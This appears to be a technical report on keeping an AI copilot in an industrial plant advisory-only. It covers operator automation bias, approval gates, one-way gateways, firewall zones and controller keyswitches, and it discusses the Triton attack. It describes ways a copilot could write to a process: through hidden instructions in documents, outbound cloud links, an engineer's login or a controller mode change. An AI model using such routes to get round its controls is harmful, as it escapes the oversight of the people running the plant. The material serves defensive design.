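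Pre-approved ranges work best for setpoints. The write guard's cumulative limit still has to apply, because 36 increases of 0.5 °C on the same tank would add up to 18 °C. The review time saved by different methods can overlap. If the 20 proposals that a threshold removes are all small setpoint changes that the plant has pre-approved, the threshold saves no additional review time.

The four-minute average probably flatters the gate, because nobody can review a program edit that quickly. If each of the six edits takes 20 minutes, the total becomes

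54 × 4 + 6 × 20 = 336 minutes

or almost half the shift. Pre-approving the small changes reduces this to 192 minutes. If the edits then go to an engineer, the operator is left with 18 proposals and 72 minutes of review, a tenth of the shift. The price is delay, since an edit that the copilot proposes on Friday evening may wait until Monday.

An operator can also reduce the load without a change to the approval gate by reading less of each proposal. Reviewing 60 proposals in half an hour leaves 30 seconds for each, which is too little time to compare the stated reason with the trend behind it.

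## When operators accept nearly every recommendation

An advisory-only copilot can end up controlling the heated tank if the operator enters every setpoint it recommends. Nobody has to plan this. Suppose 3 per cent of the recommendations are wrong and a proper check takes four minutes. To find one wrong recommendation, the operator has to check about 33, which takes

(1 / 0.03) × 4 ≈ 133 minutes

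The other 32 checks only confirm that the copilot was right, and if managers judge the shift by its output, those checks look like lost time. An operator who rarely diagnoses a fault alone also gets slower at it, so checking takes longer. A more accurate copilot makes skipping checks more tempting. If only 1 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, finding one error takes 400 minutes of checking. This is consistent with research summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which shows that people monitor highly reliable systems less well than unreliable ones.

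Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by raising the tank to 78 °C because the copilot misread a trend. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem, such as a stuck steam valve, because the copilot didn't flag it. An approval gate can stop a commission error but not an omission error, because in an omission error the operator has no recommendation to reject.

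### Experiments with a simulated control room

The most relevant experiments use AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. As in a plant, the system runs by itself until a valve leaks or a sensor fails, and the operator then has to find the cause. An automated aid offers a diagnosis, which the operator can check by calling up data on the relevant flows, tank levels and trends.

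Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students and split them into four groups of 14. The first group had no aid, the second had an aid that only named the fault, and the third had one that also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid carried out the actions once the student confirmed them, much like a copilot behind an approval gate. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail and that they should check every diagnosis.

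The aid was right 18 times in a row, and students who used it diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for the group without it. When it then gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it, while 13 of the 14 without one found the true fault. Among students whose aid only named faults, 43 per cent followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 36 per cent of those whose aid could act. That difference could easily be chance, so withholding the power to act gave no measurable protection against a wrong diagnosis.

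Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", and their second experiment, with 88 students, supported the idea. They stopped the simulation right after the wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven students had followed the aid. Five of them had done a complete check, but four of those five could not correctly report the readings they had just opened.

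In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested 23 students for both kinds of error. The first time the aid failed to report a fault, 80 per cent of the students who had only been told it might fail also missed the fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced such failures in training. That training did not reduce commission errors. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost equal numbers from each group.

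Decision aids help operators when they work well. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people handle upsets in a simulated formaldehyde plant, with or without AI recommendations. They report lower perceived workload and better awareness of the situation when recommendations were available. They also cite a study of 32 graduate students in which a support system for nuclear operators cut errors by 25 per cent.

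### People working with language-model advice

The experiment most similar to using a live copilot comes from medicine. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. In some, an assistant built on a language model listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the right one in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it.

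When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time when the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8 per cent of the time when the doctor couldn't. The same cases are hard for doctors and models, so people who appear to accept wrong advice would sometimes have made the same mistake without it. The 17-point gap is a better estimate of the assistant's influence, though it was not statistically significant.

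In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot whose answers the researchers controlled. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people without help got about 46 per cent right. Accuracy rose to 71 per cent when the chatbot was right and fell to 31 per cent when it was wrong. Across 1,372 participants, people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Time pressure and financial rewards changed overall accuracy, but faulty advice still lowered it.

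Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to keep people from accepting bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared trained doctors who received some erroneous advice with others who received only error-free advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, doctors scored 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 14 points lower when some of the advice was wrong.

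### From students and doctors to plant operators

Experience only partly protects operators from accepting wrong recommendations. An experienced operator knows the plant far better than a student knows AutoCAMS after a few hours, and may notice that a recommendation makes no sense. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. However, the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than would be acceptable in a plant.

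*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) provides the best evidence against a simple transfer. Licensed nuclear crews worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of their control room. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and their awareness of the situation improved.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that a valve failed in that study but the software assisting the crews never did, so the crews never had to reject wrong advice. Each condition also had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The objection is sound, but it doesn't prove that the study's conclusion is false. Wickens and colleagues' own case rests on an analysis of 18 studies, and they concede that it lacked real operators in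 complex settings.

Plant operators will probably also follow some wrong advice and make mistakes they would have avoided alone, because Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found the bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. The percentages are much less transferable, because the students used their aid for hours and operators will use a copilot for years. Years of good advice could make operators better at spotting errors, but could just as easily make them more trusting.

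### About one wrong action per shift

The number of wrong actions that reach the plant is

recommendations × error rate × acceptance rate of wrong advice

With 40 recommendations a shift, 3 per cent of them wrong, and an operator who accepts 80 per cent of the wrong ones, this gives

40 × 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.96

Without human review, all 1.2 wrong actions per shift (40 × 0.03) would reach the plant. Review removes only a fifth of them, which at two shifts a day leaves about 700 a year instead of 876. The 80 per cent acceptance rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table applies acceptance rates from the experiments to the same 40 recommendations.

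| Acceptance rate of wrong advice | Wrong actions per shift | Share removed by review |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent (assumed) | 0.96 | 20 per cent |
| 74 per cent (Bahner and colleagues) | 0.89 | 26 per cent |
| 43 per cent (Manzey and colleagues, first experiment) | 0.51 | 57 per cent |
| 20 per cent (second experiment, no earlier failure) | 0.25 | 80 per cent |
| 5 per cent (second experiment, after an earlier failure) | 0.05 | 95 per cent |

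The true figure may be towards the top of the table, because the wrong recommendations that pass the plant's automatic checks and reach the operator are the plausible ones. The formula counts only what the copilot recommends, so omission errors are additional.

A plant that tracks only the overall acceptance rate would hardly notice any of this. Suppose two operators accept all 38.8 correct recommendations in an average shift. One also accepts 80 per cent of the wrong ones and the other accepts 20 per cent. Their overall rates are

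(38.8 + 0.96) / 40 = 99.4 per cent
(38.8 + 0.24) / 40 = 97.6 per cent

The less careful operator lets through four times as many wrong actions as the more careful one, yet their acceptance rates differ by less than two percentage points. An operator who rejects every tenth recommendation without reading it has an acceptance rate of 90 per cent and appears to be the most critical of the three, but lets through 1.08 wrong actions per shift.

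Published results can mislead in the same way. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists dropped a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 per cent. That rate is low partly because the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right. In a flight simulation in the NASA-funded report *Automation*, an aid raised overall accuracy from 83.7 to 88.7 per cent, but on the six events where the aid failed, people without it were 97 per cent accurate. Overall accuracy with the aid almost exactly equalled the aid's own reliability of 88 per cent, roughly what one would expect if people simply followed its recommendations.

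### Evidence, confidence and reasons

Emerson says its Virtual Advisor lets operators see the supporting evidence so they can check that an answer is correct. Whether this helps depends on how easy the evidence is to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI software auditors that also summarises research on people, notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Operators could easily check an answer against a graph that shows the steam valve open and no steam flowing, but probably not against three fluent paragraphs about heat transfer.

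In an experiment described in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed wrong recommendations 60.6 per cent of the time with a more transparent aid and 51.3 per cent of the time with the ordinary one. The difference was not significant, but nothing in it suggests that transparency helped. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found benefits from transparency when single components were automated, but could not reproduce them for automation that carried out procedures, which is closer to what an agent does.

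A confidence rating could direct the operator's time to the recommendations that need it. Suppose the copilot marks 8 of its 40 recommendations as uncertain, and these include, on average, 1.0 of the 1.2 wrong ones. Checking those eight takes 32 minutes and could catch five-sixths of the errors. If the ratings are no better than chance, the eight include only 0.24 wrong ones on average, and the operator accepts the other 32 unchecked. A plant should compare the ratings with actual outcomes before it displays them.

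It is probably a mistake to ask operators for a reason only when they reject a recommendation, as many approval screens would naturally do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting them took extra effort. Requiring a reason for acceptance as well would even out the effort, but operators could paste in the copilot's explanation. It would be better to have them type in a relevant reading, such as the current steam flow, rather than just open it, because people can open a reading without taking it in. None of these experiments tested that idea.

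*Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the recommendation reduces over-reliance. Deciding first also gives up most of the time the copilot saves, so it suits a change to an interlock better than a half-degree change to a setpoint. Another option is to help operators earlier in their reasoning. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared ready-made recommendations with continuous support for 32 professional pilots choosing where to divert a flight, and its results challenge the assumption that an aid should centre on recommendations.

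A second reviewer may help less than hoped. *Check the box!* reports that crews in a flight simulation were as prone to automation bias as individuals. Holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias in another simulation, and so did telling them about it and encouraging them to verify. But Manzey's students had also received a clear warning, and 18 of 42 still followed the wrong diagnosis.

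### Planted errors and practice without the copilot

Letting operators experience a failure works better than warning them about one. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, half the students saw the aid make one wrong diagnosis at the start. At the end, 2 of these 44 students followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure. The first group's trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking thoroughly until the session ended. The experiment does not show whether the effect would last for months.

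A plant could give operators the same experience by inserting deliberately wrong recommendations, provided that the gate blocks their execution. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that training should also include faults that the copilot fails to report, because practice with one kind of failure didn't protect against the other. Operators should practice these silent failures in a simulator, since hiding a real fault from them would be reckless.

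Planted errors also measure how often operators accept wrong recommendations, which the overall acceptance rate does not show. If operators accept 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 80 per cent, with a margin of about 11 points either way. At one planted error per shift, the test takes 50 shifts and raises the number of wrong recommendations operators see from 1.2 to 2.2 per shift. Operators may then come to distrust the copilot more than its own error rate warrants.

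Using a copilot may also affect operators' own skills. When Manzey's students had to manage without the aid again, those whose aid had only advised them were better than before at keeping the oxygen level in range. Those whose aid had carried out the actions had not improved. No group got worse at diagnosis. This supports having operators make changes by hand, but the loss was small and the experiment lasted only two days. Manzey and colleagues think the experiment may underestimate the loss in real workplaces over months and years. *Trusting the Tool* reports that fluent help from language models left people feeling they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. Regular shifts without the copilot, or sessions on a simulator, would show whether operators can still work out why the tank runs cold.

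Tracking overrides is useful only if somebody later establishes whether each recommendation was right. The plant can then compare how often operators accept right and wrong advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports acceptance rates of 75.3 per cent for right advice and 56.6 per cent for wrong advice, a gap of about 19 points. If the gap were zero, the review would have no value, however many recommendations operators rejected. Decision times may also help, because an operator who spends exactly as long on planted errors as on sound advice is probably not taking in the readings.

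### The cost of rejecting good advice

People in the same experiment also made the opposite mistake, rejecting about a quarter of the correct recommendations. Psychologists call this disuse, and false alarms often cause it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access missed most of the possible gain.

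For a plant, the balance depends on what each mistake costs. At the acceptance rates in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, operators would reject

38.8 × 0.247 ≈ 9.6 good recommendations
1.2 × 0.434 ≈ 0.52 wrong ones

per shift. Compared with accepting everything, this pays only if a wrong action costs on average at least 18 times as much as a missed good one. If the copilot mostly suggests small savings in steam and a wrong setpoint can spoil a batch, it easily might. When the copilot recommends opening a vent because pressure is rising, the operator who rejects good advice may be making the more expensive mistake.

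## Network zones and one-way gateways

Human review stops only some of the wrong actions that a copilot recommends. A plant can prevent the copilot from acting on its own by having no connection that carries messages from it to the controller. The copilot then can't change the heated tank's setpoint, even if it has misread the request or followed an instruction hidden in a document.

### Zones, conduits and the buffer network

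Under the IEC 62443 security standards, plant owners divide their equipment into zones and control the connections between them, called conduits. A committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA) was working on this idea well before the first standards came out in 2007. ISA's *How to Define Zones and Conduits* defines a zone as a group of assets with the same cybersecurity requirements. The American edition of the part on risk assessment (ISA, 2020) defines a conduit as a group of communication channels that link two or more zones and share security requirements.

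Zones differ from Purdue levels, which sort equipment by function. The tank's controller and the operator's screen are on different levels but could share a zone. Two identical computers on one desk may belong in different zones if only one receives email. ISA prescribes no standard layout because risks differ from plant to plant. The owner assesses each zone and conduit and sets a target security level for it.

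Every asset in the control system has to belong to a zone, according to Cisco's summary *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3*, so an owner who adds a copilot has to choose a zone for it. Under the definition of a conduit, a channel that copies tank temperatures to a copilot should not share a conduit with the channel a vendor uses for remote maintenance, because the vendor's channel has to carry commands.

A buffer network, called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, usually sits between the plant and the business network. In NIST's example for a distributed control system, all communication between the two sides has to go through services in the buffer. NIST also recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between adjacent levels, so that a business computer at level 4 can't directly reach anything at levels 0 to 2. A planner who wants last week's tank temperatures queries a server in the buffer network.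 An intruder on the planner's computer can attack that server but can't directly reach the controller, although NIST warns that intruders can use a compromised buffer service to get into the plant.

### How a unidirectional gateway works

NIST's glossary defines a *unidirectional gateway* as a combination of hardware and software. The hardware lets data flow out of one network and is physically unable to send anything back. In a typical design, a single optical fibre connects a light source on the plant side to a light detector on the outer side. The plant side has no detector and the outer side has no light source, so a command from a copilot on the outer side cannot reach the plant through the gateway.

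Owl Cyber Defense's *Why Data Diodes Are Critical to Modern Critical Infrastructure Security* describes a data diode as a pair of modules, one that only sends and one that only receives. Waterfall Security uses "data diode" for the hardware alone, whereas NIST's *Data Diode* uses the term as another name for a unidirectional gateway.

The hardware would be of little use without the software, because most industrial and database protocols expect replies. OPC UA, for example, normally runs over TCP, which can't even open a connection until both sides have exchanged messages. The gateway's software therefore holds a separate two-way conversation on each side of the fibre:

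1. The sender logs in to the plant's historian or controller as an ordinary client and collects new values.
2. It adds a time stamp and a sequence number and transmits the values without waiting for a reply.
3. The receiver checks each packet and writes the values to a second historian, or to an OPC UA server that imitates the one in the plant.
4. The copilot queries this copy.

The copilot queries only the copy, so it adds no polling load in the plant, but it can see only the values the sender collects.

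This arrangement is older than copilots. *Situational Awareness For Electric Utilities* (McCarthy, Alexander and colleagues, 2019) describes a security-monitoring system that collected data at a real cogeneration plant for analysis in a NIST laboratory. NIST's installation guide for the project lists a Waterfall gateway at the plant and the same brand of historian at both sites.

An imitation server can also mislead the copilot if it accepts writes. Suppose the real tank is at 55 °C. The copilot changes the setpoint on the imitation server to 62 °C, gets a success code, reads 62 back and tells the operator that the tank is heating up. Nothing has changed in the plant, but the operator may wait an hour for the tank to warm. The imitation server should therefore refuse writes from everything except the gateway's receiver.

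### Missing packets

In ordinary network traffic, the receiver acknowledges the packets it gets, and the sender resends any that go missing. A one-way fibre can't carry acknowledgements or resend requests back to the sender, so the sender can't detect lost packets.

Sending everything twice helps. Suppose the sender transmits one packet of tank values per second and one packet in 10,000 goes missing. The copy then loses

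86,400 × 1/10,000 ≈ 8.6 packets a day

If the sender transmits each packet twice and losses are independent, the copy loses

86,400 × (1/10,000)² ≈ 0.0009 packets a day

or about one every three years. But losses often come in bursts. If the receiver restarts and is away for two minutes, it misses 120 packets and probably both copies of each, unless the sender repeats them more than two minutes later.

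Sequence numbers reveal most gaps. A receiver that gets packets 4,018 and 4,021 can detect that two are missing. If the flow stops altogether, there is no later number to compare, so the sender should also transmit a regular message, known as a heartbeat. When the heartbeat stops, the receiver can raise an alarm, but only on its own side of the fibre. Someone then has to phone the plant so that an engineer can have the sender retransmit the missing period from the original historian.

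Some systems save traffic by sending a value only when it changes, which makes a lost packet more serious. If the packet reporting that a pump has stopped is lost, the copy shows the pump running until its state changes again, perhaps the next day. A gap in the sequence numbers shows that a packet was lost but not which value it affected. The receiver should then mark all its values as doubtful until the sender next transmits a complete set. With a full transmission every ten minutes, a wrong pump state would normally last ten minutes at most. The copilot also has to receive the "doubtful" mark, or it will report the old state as current.

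### A firewall set to read-only

A plant could instead let the copilot query the real OPC UA server through a firewall that permits only reads. A read still needs traffic in both directions, because the copilot's request has to enter the plant before the server can send the temperature out. The firewall must therefore inspect incoming messages and admit only the harmless ones.

A simple firewall can't tell an OPC UA read from a write, because it checks only addresses and port numbers, which are the same for both. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued with agencies from six other countries in January 2026, describes firewalls that can tell them apart by inspecting the content of each message. If the traffic is encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt it first. An intruder who takes over such a firewall may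 be able to read and alter everything that passes through it.

Ordinary mistakes can also open a write path. An engineer may allow writes for a day of commissioning and forget to remove the rule, or a software fault may let a write through as a read. Even a read request can be dangerous if an attacker has built it to exploit a flaw in the OPC UA server. NCSC points out that a misconfiguration can't turn a data diode into a two-way connection. The gateway's software can still fail, but the result is a missing or incorrect value in the copy.

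| | Read-only firewall | Unidirectional gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's requests | Enter the plant | Stop at the copy |
| What prevents a write | Rules and software that recognise writes | No physical path into the plant |
| Likely result of a wrong setting | A write may get through | The copy has gaps or errors |
| Data available | Any value the server offers, when asked | Values the sender collects, slightly older |
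| Approved remote writes | Possible after a rule change | Impossible through the gateway |

The firewall gives the copilot fresher and more complete data. If the controller behind it also enforces permissions, the firewall may be enough for a tank whose worst failure is a spoiled batch. NCSC suggests one-way traffic wherever possible. The simplest version can use network rules and a protocol such as UDP that needs no replies. NCSC also suggests considering hardware controls where the threat or the risk is high.

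### Four places for a copilot

A copilot's parts can run in different places. Siemens' Eigen agent for TIA Portal, for example, splits its work between the engineering workstation and Siemens' cloud. The location of the software that runs the tool calls matters most for write access, because that software makes the changes. The model's location determines which connections have to stay open.

| Where the tool calls run | What the copilot could change there | What blocks a write to the controller | How a write could still get through |
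|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Its copy of the data; projects stored in the cloud | The plant accepts no connections from outside | Software in the plant fetches commands from the cloud |
| Business network | Orders, schedules and other business records | Firewall rules; no direct route to levels 0 to 2 | The plant automatically imports an altered order or recipe |
| Buffer network | The copied historian, if it accepts writes | A one-way gateway, or firewall rules and controller permissions | A firewall rule lets the buffer server open a session with the controller |
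| Engineering workstation | The project, device settings and possibly the running program | Only the workstation's software and the controller's own protections | The copilot uses the engineer's login |

The cloud row depends on the difference between which side opens a connection and which way commands flow over it. NCSC recommends that all connections to the control network start from inside it, so that the plant has no open ports for outsiders to try. But a program in the plant can open a connection to the vendor's cloud and then receive tool calls over it, which lets the copilot write the tank's setpoint even though every connection is outbound. If a product is described as using "outbound connections only", the owner still has to ask what it can receive over those connections.

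A copilot on the business network can endanger the process indirectly. If it changes an order from 500 to 5,000 kg and the plant imports orders automatically, it has in effect written to the process. NCSC recommends checking data at such boundaries against a schema, which defines the allowed structure and values. A schema with a maximum of 1,000 kg would reject the 5,000 kg order but accept one incorrectly changed to 550 kg.

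A one-way gateway between the plant and the buffer network blocks writes from a copilot in the buffer. If the owner instead puts the gateway between the buffer and the business network, the copilot is on the plant's side of it, and only firewall rules and permissions can stop its writes.

A copilot on an engineering workstation inside the plant is already past the network boundary. If its model runs in the cloud, one-way hardware lets the engineer's question leave the plant but blocks the answer. The owner then has to open a two-way connection, run a model locally, or keep the copilot on a workstation outside the plant network and bring in the finished project by another route. December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners advises owners to ask vendors whether a product can run on site or without continuous internet access. For project-editing copilots, whether a plant can keep its one-way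 boundary may depend on the vendor's answer.

### What the agencies recommend

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners prefer that plants supply data to AI by pushing it out or sending it through an intermediary, with no lasting inbound access in either case. When the data must reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and "audited staging buffers", meaning intermediate stores whose contents and transfers someone can check.

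NCSC's guidance gives a specific design for this. The plant copies its historian one way to a second historian in the buffer network, and business systems query the second one through a secure web interface. NCSC also recommends that monitoring, analytics and business systems observe and analyse without any direct control over plant equipment. A copilot that explains trends is this kind of system, which is an argument for keeping it advisory-only. However, NCSC is writing about software in general, and it presents its principles as goals rather than minimum requirements.

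On 29 April 2026, CISA, the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State published the guide *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*. Under zero trust, a user or device does not get access just because it is inside the network, and the owner plans as if an intruder were inside too. The guide has no section on AI, but much of it applies to copilots.

Even with zero trust, the agencies recommend barriers at the edge of the plant as well as controls inside it. They describe traffic in segmented plant networks as "primarily unidirectional", with the plant pushing data out, and list data diodes among the tools for enforcing this. They also warn that segmentation is not foolproof, since people can bridge isolated networks or write firewall rules that are too permissive. They tell buyers to avoid products that rely on isolation alone for security.

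Inside the plant, the guide recommends read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC, such as those OPC UA offers. These permissions can restrict a copilot on the plant's side of the boundary, which a gateway can't do. But the agencies say that applying office-style zero trust wholesale to plants is neither reasonable nor feasible. Where a device can't check who is sending a command, they recommend other controls around it, such as dividing the network further.

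Plants often intend remote access for read-only monitoring, but CISA and its co-authors say plants can't enforce that limit without privileged access management, which restricts and monitors the accounts that can make changes. A vendor's "read-only" support connection for a copilot deserves the same suspicion until the owner knows what prevents it from writing.

### What one-way hardware does not cover

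A gateway can't stop an operator who reads "set the tank to 78 °C" from entering the number. It may even make the copilot seem safer than it is, because people can mistake an AI that can't control the plant directly for one that can't harm it. The evidence on how readily people follow wrong advice applies equally to advice from behind a data diode.

The gateway also complicates the operator's work. An operator can't question an outside copilot from the plant's own screens, because the one-way gateway would block the answer. The control room needs a second computer on another network, and the operator has to copy any accepted value by hand. Copying gives the operator a moment to reconsider the value, but it also allows typing errors, such as entering 82 instead of 62.

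One-way hardware secures only the connection it is on. NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link that is part of the plant's edge but appears on no network diagram. CISA and its co-authors call removable media a significant route for attackers in isolated plants. A plant that brings in copilot-written projects on USB drives has therefore replaced a network connection with another route for attackers.

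Maintenance creates further exceptions. McCarthy and colleagues' cogeneration project included a way to manage equipment remotely, and Waterfall supplied its Secure Bypass product along with its one-way gateway. A plant may have good reasons for a second route, but if that route is open while the copilot is running, the gateway no longer guarantees that the copilot is advisory-only.

A one-way gateway lets nothing into the plant, so it also blocks remote changes that a person has approved. An approval gate can still work if the copilot's tools, the gate and the approver's screen are all inside the plant. If the copilot is outside, a second diode pointing inwards could carry its changes. NCSC calls this an anti-pattern, a design to avoid, when software on the plant side has to process the untrusted content and manage the exchange. Together the two diodes restore a two-way connection, and an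 attacker can again target the software that reads the incoming messages.

For exchanges that must go both ways, NCSC describes "Cross Domain" systems, which combine several security controls and use hardware to verify the structure of incoming content. A request to change a setpoint would suit this check because it needs only a tag and a number in a fixed format. A control program would be much harder to check, because a program that mistakenly uses "and" instead of "or" still has a valid structure.

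NCSC notes that a plant may be able to keep a data diode running during a cyberattack while it cuts its other connections, so engineers outside can still see what the process is doing. A copilot in the buffer network could keep analysing the tank's data, but its advice would have to reach the control room by telephone.

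## Controller keyswitches and hardware write protection

A gateway at the plant's edge can't restrict a copilot that runs on an engineering workstation inside the plant. Many controllers also have a mode switch on the front panel, which often needs a key. Its position determines whether the controller accepts a new program over the network, and only a person at the cabinet can turn it. On some controllers, the switch does not block setpoint changes.

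### What each position allows

The mode switch on Rockwell's Logix controllers has three positions. In the RUN position, the controller blocks online edits, program downloads and firmware updates, according to Rockwell Automation's *Change the Operation Mode*. The Tricon, a controller for safety instrumented systems now sold by Schneider Electric, has four positions, which Invensys' *Planning and Installation Guide for Tricon v9–v10 Systems* (2009) describes. The table shows what software can do in each position except the Tricon's STOP, which normally halts the control program.

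| Switch position | Download a program | Edit logic online | Change the operating mode | Write data values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logix RUN | No | No | No | Not on the list of blocked functions |
| Logix REM (remote) | Yes, after switching to Remote Program mode | Yes | Yes | Not on the list of blocked functions |
| Logix PROG (program) | Yes | Yes | No | Not on the list, but the control program isn't running |
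| Tricon RUN | No | No | Can't override the key | No, unless the control program allows it |
| Tricon REMOTE | No | No | Can't override the key | Yes |
| Tricon PROGRAM | Yes | Yes | Can control the controller, but can't override the key | Yes |

The REM position gives a Logix controller less protection than it may appear to. Rockwell Automation's *Controller Operation Modes* says that in Remote Run mode the controller runs the process and accepts online edits, but not a full download. Engineering software can, however, switch it to Remote Program mode, which stops the control program and allows a download. The outputs then go to a preset state, which Rockwell warns can be dangerous. A copilot with permission to change the mode could therefore stop the heated tank's temperature control without editing any code. With the switch at PROG, software can load a new program but can't start it until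 someone turns the switch.

Similar labels have different effects on the two controllers. REM on a Logix controller allows downloads, while REMOTE on a Tricon allows value writes but not downloads. PROG stops a Logix program, so people soon notice a switch left there. A Tricon can keep running its program at PROGRAM while accepting changes, so a key left in that position may go unnoticed for months.

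### Setpoints with the switch at RUN

If the tank has a Logix controller with its switch at RUN, a copilot can't download new logic to it, even with an engineer's login. The copilot could probably still set the tank to 78 °C, because writing a value is not among the five functions that Rockwell's manual lists as blocked in Run mode. The manual doesn't mention operator screens, but it says the controller can exchange data with other controllers in this mode. Operators need to change setpoints during production, so a switch that blocked those writes would be impractical on most process controllers.

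The Tricon is stricter, because at RUN it also rejects value writes from either the engineering software or another device. But Invensys' *Communication Guide for Tricon v9–v10 Systems* (2009) describes a function that lets the control program open a chosen range of memory to outside writes while the key stays at RUN. A separate setting blocks outside writes to the outputs in every key position. An engineer therefore has to check the program and its settings as well as the key to find out what a copilot could change.

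The controller's own program can provide the missing limit on setpoints. *Secure programming techniques for PLC*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), recommends that the PLC check whether values entered on the operator's screen are admissible. If the tank's program rejects any setpoint above 75 °C, keeping the switch at RUN prevents a copilot from editing that rule. However, the limit has to be a fixed number in the program. If the program reads it from a variable that other software can write, the copilot could raise the limit and then the setpoint.

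Official advice doesn't always make this distinction. In July 2026 the FBI and other agencies told owners of Rockwell controllers to put the mode switch in the run position, repeating advice the FBI had published in April. Their advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), describes intruders tampering with project files and putting false data on operators' displays. The switch is a much better defence against the tampering than against the false data. The Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* passes on federal advice that water systems keep PLCs in run mode "to prevent remote modification", which is accurate for programs but may not be for setpoints.

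### The Triton attack of 2017

In June and August 2017, intruders used malware called Triton against the Tricon safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

The intruders loaded the Triton malware onto a Tricon controller as a new control program. According to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory, this required the controller's key to be at PROGRAM. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* states that it was, while Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* says only that it "allegedly" was. At RUN, the controller would have refused the program. The plant was lucky that bugs in the malware caused several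 controllers to detect an anomaly and shut the plant down safely. The investigation of that shutdown uncovered the intruders.

A controller with its key left at PROGRAM would be just as open to a copilot's mistaken download, though the case didn't involve a language model.

Once installed, Triton carried out the intruders' commands in every key position, including RUN, according to CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019). Unlike a one-way gateway, a keyswitch relies on the controller's own software to block changes. If an intruder has altered that software, the key may no longer block them. Turning the key back to RUN also doesn't undo a change that the controller has already accepted.

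*Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes another way around the key. The Tricon's network module runs its own software, and Dragos found flaws in it that an intruder could exploit with the key at RUN. Schneider has fixed them, but Dragos thinks other safety controllers with add-on network modules probably have similar weaknesses. These routes take considerable skill, but a switch at RUN is one of the strongest barriers a plant can have against a copilot that sends an unwanted download through the ordinary engineering software.

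### Instruments, passwords and memory

Many pressure and temperature transmitters have a write-protect switch or jumper under the cover. With protection on, the instrument keeps measuring, but its configuration can't be changed. A copilot then couldn't rescale the tank's temperature sensor so that 80 °C reads as 70 °C. To allow such a change, a technician has to go to the instrument and open it. Other instruments have only a software lock, which someone may be able to release over the network, so a buyer should check which kind a device has.

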